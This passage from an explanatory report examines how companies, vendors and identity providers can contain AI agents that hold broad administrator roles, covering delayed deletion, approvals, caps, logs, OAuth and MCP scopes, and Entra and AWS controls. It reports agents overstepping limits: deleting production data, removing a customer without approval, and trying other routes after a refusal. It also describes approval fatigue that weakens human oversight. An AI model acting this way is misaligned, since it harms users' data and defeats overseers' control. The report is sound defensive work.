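*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if another action restores the exact previous state. An action is irreversible if making up for it is impossible or would cost too much. Vendors can often make an action reversible by changing how the application carries it out.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes on to its next tool call. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Neither change narrowed anyone's permissions. A token that could delete a production volume in April can still do so, but the customer now has two days to recover the volume.

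A two-day delay would have been enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the problem the next morning. It may be too short for an internal application that nobody uses at weekends, since a volume deleted at six on Friday evening would be permanently lost at six on Sunday. The delay also applies only to deleting a whole volume. An agent that can log in to the database can still delete every record in it, much as Replit's agent destroyed live records without deleting the database.

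Backups can cover these cases if the agent's credential can't delete them. In the training application, a separate program could export all the records each night to storage that no Administrator of the application can reach. The company would then lose at most a day's changes. But it would have another Administrator credential and another copy of everyone's data to protect. It would also need to practise restoring the records, because an export is of little use if the application can't import it.

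*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the affected data just before each destructive action, so that undoing a mistake doesn't also undo the rest of the day's work. This requires a program that can recognise destructive actions before they happen. Ways to roll back changes are still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

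Another approach is to hold changes until someone has had a chance to review them. Railway can collect changes to a project and show them to the customer before they take effect. The company with the training application could have the agent write a list of proposed deactivations, which an ordinary program would carry out the next morning unless HR objected. The disadvantage is that an employee dismissed in the afternoon would keep access overnight.

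With this arrangement, the agent might not need to be an Administrator. If the program can match HR's list to the accounts by itself, the agent might not be needed at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk.

### What nobody can undo

The company loses control of some effects as soon as they happen, such as an export of records to an outsider. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore doesn't count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. The company can apologize for a mistaken email, but the recipient has already read it. If it sends a payment by mistake, it can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse.

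Recovery can even repeat such effects. *Always-On Agents* describes failures in which an agent restarts after an interruption and carries out the same action again. If that action is a payment, the company pays twice.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls, or about one in 125, appeared to be irreversible. A model made these estimates. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. The share would probably be much higher for an agent that pays invoices or writes to customers.

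### Approval of each action

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to ask a person first. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval is a safeguard only if the agent can't produce it itself and it covers exactly the action the agent then takes. They compare this requirement with European payment rules, which require the code a customer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that it stops working if either changes.

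In the training application, the approver should see "Deactivate account 2117, Maria Lopez, Sales", and the approval should work once, for that account only. A trusted program should write this description from the actual request, because the agent might describe it wrongly. Approving a general request such as "Allow the agent to update accounts?" would give the agent almost as much freedom as before. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

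Even a well-designed approval request depends on someone reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

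### How carefully people approve

Several 2026 studies, mostly of programmers, measured how people respond to permission requests. The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

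Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than employees would. But that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had equally little to lose at the beginning.

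Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they think about larger decisions. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. Some were easy to excuse, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed. They allowed 32% of the other six. But 35% let the assistant permanently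 delete an old timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, a higher rate than in the group without rules. The comparison is tentative because Yan assigned some of the people in this group after the random assignment had ended, and nobody's real data was at risk. Still, it suggests that an "ask" rule may only postpone a decision that people will then make less carefully.

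Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%) as the others (67%). Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they did this, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the results agree with the experiments.

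Users can supervise an agent without approving each action. In Anthropic's data on agent autonomy, new users of its coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. This is reasonable when they can reverse a mistake, but interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

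The evidence favours asking for approval rarely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500, and argues that the second wastes the reviewer's limited attention. An agent can make fewer requests if it works freely in an isolated environment, where it can do little harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut its coding agent's requests by 84%. In the training application, one weekly request listing five names and account numbers would probably get more attention than a request for every click.

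A refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. If HR refuses to let the agent deactivate someone, the agent shouldn't be able to do it by uploading a new staff list. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal.

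### A second approver

A company can require two people to approve the most damaging operations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended this in March 2026, after an attack on Stryker, a medical technology company. According to a report cited by HIPAA Journal, the attackers took over an administrator's account, created another account with wider powers, and used it to wipe devices through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing a company's computers and phones. The attackers were people, not an AI agent, but they reportedly needed only an administrator's role and Intune's ordinary wipe command.

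CISA (2026) urged organisations to turn on an Intune setting that requires a second administrator's account to approve sensitive changes, including wiping devices, running scripts and changing roles. Role changes must require approval because an intruder could otherwise create a new administrator and use that account as the second approver. An agent must not have access to both accounts, because it could then approve its own changes.

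The second approver may be just as inattentive as the first. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. Requiring two approvals protects much better against one stolen account than against a harmful request that looks routine. The training application has no setting for this, so the company would need a gateway to hold the request until both people had approved it.

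### Caps on number and value

A rate cap limits damage even if nobody is monitoring the agent. If the gateway allows one deactivation a minute, the agent can deactivate five accounts in a five-minute session, as many as the weekly job requires, instead of 3,000. The agent could still deactivate the wrong five, but the company can quickly reactivate them.

A cap has to limit the quantity that determines the damage. For exports, the company should limit the number of records, because even with a limit of ten calls a week, an agent could leak 4,000 records in one call. Payments need a limit on the total as well as on each payment, as Kodathala and colleagues point out. With only a $500 limit per payment, an agent could send $10,000 in 20 payments.

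Caps also block unusual but legitimate work. If the company closes an office and 200 people leave at once, the agent will stop after closing the first few accounts. Somebody then has to raise the limit for that job and remember to lower it again, but a person should review a request to close 200 accounts anyway.

### Logs that record the task

These measures won't help for long if nobody notices when something goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys, and keeping the logs where the agent can't change them. In the training application, an Administrator might be able to erase the log, so the company should copy each entry to another system immediately.

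A separate identity shows which agent deactivated account 2117, but not whether the account belonged to a leaver. Surapani and colleagues recommend also recording the task that led to the action, who authorised it, the inputs to the call and the rule that allowed it. The log entry could then include "leavers' list for 4 December, line 3, approved by HR".

With that information, a simple program can check every deactivation against the leavers' list and disable the agent's account if one doesn't match. The damage done before then depends on how fast the agent can work. If the program takes a minute to react, an agent making ten calls a second can deactivate 600 accounts, while one capped at one call a minute can deactivate only one or two. A log can also show the company whose records were leaked and whom to warn, though it can't bring the records back.

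Many organisations don't have logs like this. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Complete logs contain a lot of personal data, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

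### Measures and harms compared

| Measure | Stops | Reduces | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute administrator access | Use of the credential after it expires | The number of accounts the agent can change | Mistakes and leaks during the session |
| Test copy | Changes to live data | The number of mistakes that reach the live application | Leaks, if the copy contains real records |
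| Read-only replica | Changes to the original | – | Leaks |
| Separate instance for each division | Access to other divisions' data | The size of any accident or leak | Misuse within the division |
| Delayed deletion | – | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Overwritten records, leaks, payments and messages |
| Backups under a different credential | Deletion of the backups by the agent | Loss of data | Leaks, payments and messages |
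| Approval of the exact request | Use of the approval for a different action | Harmful actions, if the approver reads the request | Harm that the approver doesn't recognise |
| Second approver | Sensitive changes by one account acting alone | Mistakes by the first approver | Changes that both people approve carelessly |
| Cap on number or value | Anything above the cap | The speed of an accident | Mistakes below the cap |
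| Separate identity and task log | – | The time before someone notices | Harm done before anyone reacts |

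## Who should fix the mismatch?

Time limits, caps and backups still leave the training agent with an Administrator's role. Several organisations could address this. The application's vendor could add finer permissions. The identity provider, which supplies the software for managing a company's accounts and logins, could refuse to give agents dangerous roles. The company running the agent could build its own limits or not use an agent for the job.

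### Finer permissions from the vendor

The vendor is the obvious candidate because its code checks every request, whether it comes from a web page, an import or an API, so an agent can't get around a limit in that code by using a different route. A fix by the vendor would also protect all its customers, who would otherwise each have to build and maintain a gateway.

The work involves more than adding a name to a menu of roles. In an application with two roles, the code behind each operation may ask only whether the account is an Administrator. To let customers create roles like "Account Closer", the training application's vendor would have to:

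1. Give each of the 80 operations its own permission, and change the code behind the operation to check for it.
2. Find the other ways of making the same change. The import function can also deactivate accounts, so it would have to check what each row of an uploaded file changes.
3. Separate operations that do several things, such as an "update account" operation that can change both a person's status and their role.
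4. Decide what each permission lets its holder see, since an agent that looks up accounts doesn't need to read course results.
5. Give existing Administrators all 80 permissions, so that nothing stops working for them.

Customers could then combine the permissions themselves, and the vendor wouldn't have to name thousands of roles in advance. Limiting the agent to this week's leavers would still be difficult, because the application has no record of who they are. To make that possible, the vendor would have to let customers attach a list of account numbers to a credential.

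The main objection is that customers may ignore finer permissions, as many Salesforce customers do. A customer also can't make a vendor add them, and probably has the most influence just before signing or renewing a contract.

Some advice to customers assumes that vendors already offer narrow permissions. Microsoft tells companies to build agents' roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams. It also says every application an agent reaches should check the agent's role and scope again on each call. Both recommendations are sensible, but a customer of the training application can't follow either until the vendor supplies something narrower than Administrator.

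### Standards that carry a narrow permission

The vendor wouldn't have to invent a format for narrow permissions. In an ordinary OAuth token, a scope can express "read this person's profile" but not "pay 45 euros to Merchant A". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured description of what the token should allow. For the training application, it might look like this:

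```
{
  "type": "training_account",
  "actions": ["look_up", "deactivate"],
  "identifier": "2117"
}
```

Five of these descriptions, one for each leaver, would cover exactly the 10 operation-account pairs that the weekly job requires. The agent's software sends them to the authorization server, which issues tokens. That server obtains a person's consent where necessary and makes the approved details available to the application, which has to enforce them.

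The vendor first has to define what "training_account" means. Under the standard, an authorization server must refuse any type it doesn't recognise, and any unknown field within a type it does recognise. Without that definition, the agent's request would fail, which is safe but leaves the account open. It would be worse if the authorization server could interpret the description but the application couldn't. The token would then describe two operations on one account, but the application would check only the role and allow all 80 operations.

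Lodderstedt and colleagues list what each deployment must still decide, including the types, the wording of the consent screen and how the application will process the details. The format also doesn't guarantee narrow permissions. One of their examples has the single privilege "admin", which allows everything. A description also grants every combination of the actions and data types it lists, so one that lists reading and writing for both contacts and photos grants all four combinations. A program that should only read contacts and write photos needs two descriptions.

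An agent also needs to know which types an application accepts, and its developer currently has to find this in the documentation. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a June draft, proposes a way for software to look this up. An application that refused a request could also return the permission details the agent should ask for.

**Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one**

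*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can exchange one token for another with a narrower scope. A trusted program could exchange an HR manager's broad token for one that permits only deactivation and lasts a minute, then give the agent the new token.

However, the meaning of each scope is "service specific", so the program can only ask for a scope that the application already enforces. If the training application has no scope for deactivation, the program can't exchange the token for one limited to that task. The exchange also doesn't normally cancel the original token, so an agent that can still reach it has all of the HR manager's permissions.

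**Requesting scopes one step at a time**

The Model Context Protocol lets an agent begin with few scopes and request more when it needs them. In the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. The agent's software calls a tool on an MCP server with a token that doesn't cover the operation.
2. The server returns an "insufficient_scope" error that names the scopes the operation requires. It can work these out from the details of the request.
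3. The agent's software requests a new token with those scopes as well as the ones it requested before, and the user may have to approve them.
4. The software tries the call again, and gives up after a few failures.

Requesting scopes as they are needed is much better than requesting everything at the start, but the scopes accumulate. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that long tasks may need more privileges as new information appears. The procedure has no step for the agent to return a privilege after using it. An agent that looks up accounts in the morning and deactivates them in the afternoon will end the day with both scopes, unless the tokens expire or someone revokes them.

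Authorization is also optional in the protocol. MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent and communicate through standard input and output shouldn't use the protocol's authorization process. They get their credentials from the computer's settings, so a key with broad permissions stored there keeps those permissions.

An MCP server for the training application could offer a scope for deactivation and refuse all other operations. But the server would need an Administrator credential, because the application requires one for deactivation. The server would therefore be a gateway with a standard interface, and it would still enforce the limit outside the application.

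### Refusal by the identity provider

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a special type of identity for agents that can't be given certain powers. Microsoft explains that many powerful functions "assume a human administrator with careful intent", which an agent may not have. Customers can't make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator. They also can't give it a custom role or put it in a group that can receive roles.

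Entra also blocks some Microsoft Graph permissions. Microsoft gives four examples:

| Blocked permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| User.ReadWrite.All | Full control of all user accounts |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All | Control of users, groups, roles and directory settings |
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Management of all applications |
| Directory.AccessAsUser.All | Access to the directory as the signed-in user |

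Even an administrator can't approve these permissions for an agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, Graph returns an error when someone tries.

The best argument for having Entra enforce such a block is that a team with a deadline can't persuade its own administrator to make an exception. Microsoft advises companies that the fastest way to create a long-term risk is to give an agent an Owner or Admin role to get a pilot working and then never narrow it.

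The block still allows agents to receive many administrator roles. Microsoft writes that agents can receive only "lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)", but 55 of the 84 roles on its allowed list have "Administrator" in their names, including Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator, Teams Administrator and Billing Administrator.

Compass Security, a security testing company, tried to give agents 1,041 permissions across 79 services and applications. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 may be harmless, so the low share of refusals doesn't by itself mean Entra failed. But Compass classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous or as relevant to the most sensitive systems.

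Suppose a company wants an agent to disable departing employees' accounts in Entra itself. The company can't give the agent the User Administrator role or the User.ReadWrite.All permission. It also can't write a role for this one job, which would be the closest fit, because of the ban on custom roles. When every suitable role is blocked, Microsoft suggests that the company might use Graph permissions instead, within their limits. If the permitted ones aren't enough, a person or an ordinary program has to do the work.

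The company could also get around the block by registering the agent as an ordinary application or letting it use an administrator's session. Either would be worse than openly giving the agent a narrow role, because the agent would have more power and the log might no longer identify it as an agent. A provider that refuses to give agents broad roles should therefore offer narrow ones for common jobs.

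Entra's block doesn't narrow the training application's Administrator role. Microsoft can judge how dangerous its own roles are because it defines them, but another vendor defines "Administrator" in the training application. Entra could keep the agent from logging in, but the application would still control what the agent could do after login.

### AWS's layered limits

AWS takes a different approach in its guidance, which asks customers to set limits at several layers:

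- **The organisation.** Rules for all agent accounts prohibit services and actions that no agent should ever use.
- **The role that the agent's software runs under.** A "permission boundary" sets the most that this role can do, even if someone later gives it a broader policy.
- **The single task.** A session policy reduces the temporary credential to what the task requires.
- **The user.** When the agent acts for someone, the service that receives the request also checks that person's permissions.

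An action has to pass every layer that applies to it, so a mistake in the role's policy might do no harm if the session policy is correct. AWS also warns against adding permissions whenever an agent gets an access error, without checking whether the agent had a good reason for the request.

Microsoft's block protects customers who configure nothing, but it stops safe uses of a powerful role along with dangerous ones. AWS's layers can closely match permissions to a task, but only if the customer configures them, and developers of nearly half the Amazon applications in the Lambda study had granted more permissions than their code needed. A provider could combine the two approaches by setting a strict default that customers can replace only with a narrower, task-specific permission.

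AWS's layers of permissions work because Amazon's own services enforce them. If an agent on Amazon's cloud needs a stored Administrator key to log in to the training application, the layers can control whether it gets the key, but they can't make the application accept only deactivations.

### Limits built by the company running the agent

Surapani and colleagues place operational responsibility on the operator, the organisation that chooses the agent's tools, sets its policies and gives it credentials. This is fair, because only the operator decides to connect a particular agent to a particular account. The operator also has information that the vendor and the identity provider lack, such as who left the company on Friday in the weekly job example.

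The organization using the agents can also act on its own. Besides building a gateway, it can follow Microsoft's advice to give each agent a named owner and a written purpose, and practise disabling the agent before an emergency. Microsoft also recommends examining an agent's permissions together, because access to email, files and a code repository may be more dangerous combined than any of them alone.

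The objection is that operators are being asked to compensate for something they didn't build and can't inspect. A large bank may have the staff to build and maintain a gateway, but a company with 40 employees and one IT manager probably doesn't.

Coarse roles also make mistakes larger when operators expand an agent's access over time. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a role for reading, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant more than they intended. In an application with many roles, the agent's access might grow a little each time. In the training application, once the agent needs to make a change that a User can't, the operator has to give it a role that allows all 80 operations. The operator is responsible for granting that role, but the vendor is responsible for not offering a narrower one.

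### Keeping the task away from agents

In joint guidance of 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, repeated the warning about broad access in its announcement.

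The agencies say it is critical to follow least privilege strictly. An agent should have only the privileges its task requires, with the narrowest possible scope, and should need a fresh temporary credential for high-impact actions. The system should check the agent's permission at each request. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and a person should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records.

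In one example, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

The agencies don't address applications that don't support narrow permissions. Their closest recommendation is to introduce agents in phases and limit what they can do, for example through "restricted APIs or sandboxing". They advise developers, vendors and operators of agentic AI, but include no section for the vendor of an ordinary HR or training application that an agent logs in to.

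The two instructions conflict for the company with the training application. Administrator is the lowest role that lets the agent close accounts, so granting it could count as giving the minimum access the task requires. But the role also plainly gives broad access, which the agencies say never to grant. If the company takes that literally, it shouldn't give the agent the role. A gateway can probably satisfy both instructions, because the agent then has access to only two operations and never holds the Administrator credential.

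It is also hard to decide whether a task is low-risk. Closing an account is easy to reverse, but the agent works with HR data, which many companies would call sensitive. An agent can also carry out a task that sounds harmless in a harmful way. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The removal achieved what the user wanted, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it.

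Declining to use an agent has drawbacks too. Somebody still has to close former employees' accounts, and an account left open for a month is also a security problem. But some jobs may be unnecessary, and the agencies list reducing or eliminating low-value processes among the alternatives to an agent. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

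### An order for making the decision

The vendor is in the best position to fix the role, but the company running the agent has to decide what to do before that happens. It can work through the following steps, starting with those that put the limit inside the application:

1. **Look for a narrower role.** This includes scopes, limited tokens and accounts with lesser roles. The company should test what the role can do, because its name may be misleading.
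2. **Ask the vendor for a single-purpose interface.** Examples are a token that can only deactivate accounts, or a scheduled report with fixed contents.
3. **Add a gateway.** This is worthwhile only if the company can close the agent's other routes to the application.
4. **Contain what remains.** The company lists everything the agent could still do, then checks which of those things it could undo and how quickly.
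5. **Otherwise, decline.** A person or a fixed program does the work.

If a fixed program can do the whole job, the company can stop at any step and use that instead.

The table applies the procedure to the weekly deactivations and to another invented job. Every three months, the company must send a client the safety-course results of the 40 employees who work at the client's site. In both cases, the vendor has refused to add anything.

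| Step | Deactivate five leavers | Send 40 people's results to a client |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower role | None, because only Administrators can deactivate accounts | None, because only Administrators can export records |
| Single-purpose interface | The vendor won't offer a token for deactivation alone | The vendor won't offer a scheduled report |
| Gateway | Allows two operations, on accounts on the leavers' list | Allows the agent to read three fields for the 40 people on the site list |
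| Containment | A weekly cap, a log and quick reactivation | Can't recall results after the client receives them |
| Decision | Use the agent | Let the agent prepare the file, but have a person check and send it |

With the gateway, the worst likely result of the first job is that a wrong list temporarily locks out several employees, which most companies could accept.

Without the gateway, the company should decline. Deactivation is reversible, but the agent's Administrator credential would also let it export everyone's records, which can't be undone.

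For the second job, the gateway can stop the agent from reading anyone else's results, but it can't check whether the site list is correct. If the list includes someone who left the project last month, sending the file discloses that person's results to a client who has no right to them. The agent should therefore have no way to send the file.

A person can check 40 names against the current site list before sending it, and has to do so only once every three months. If the company can't build the gateway, an employee can export the results by hand, and the company would lose little by not using the agent for this job.
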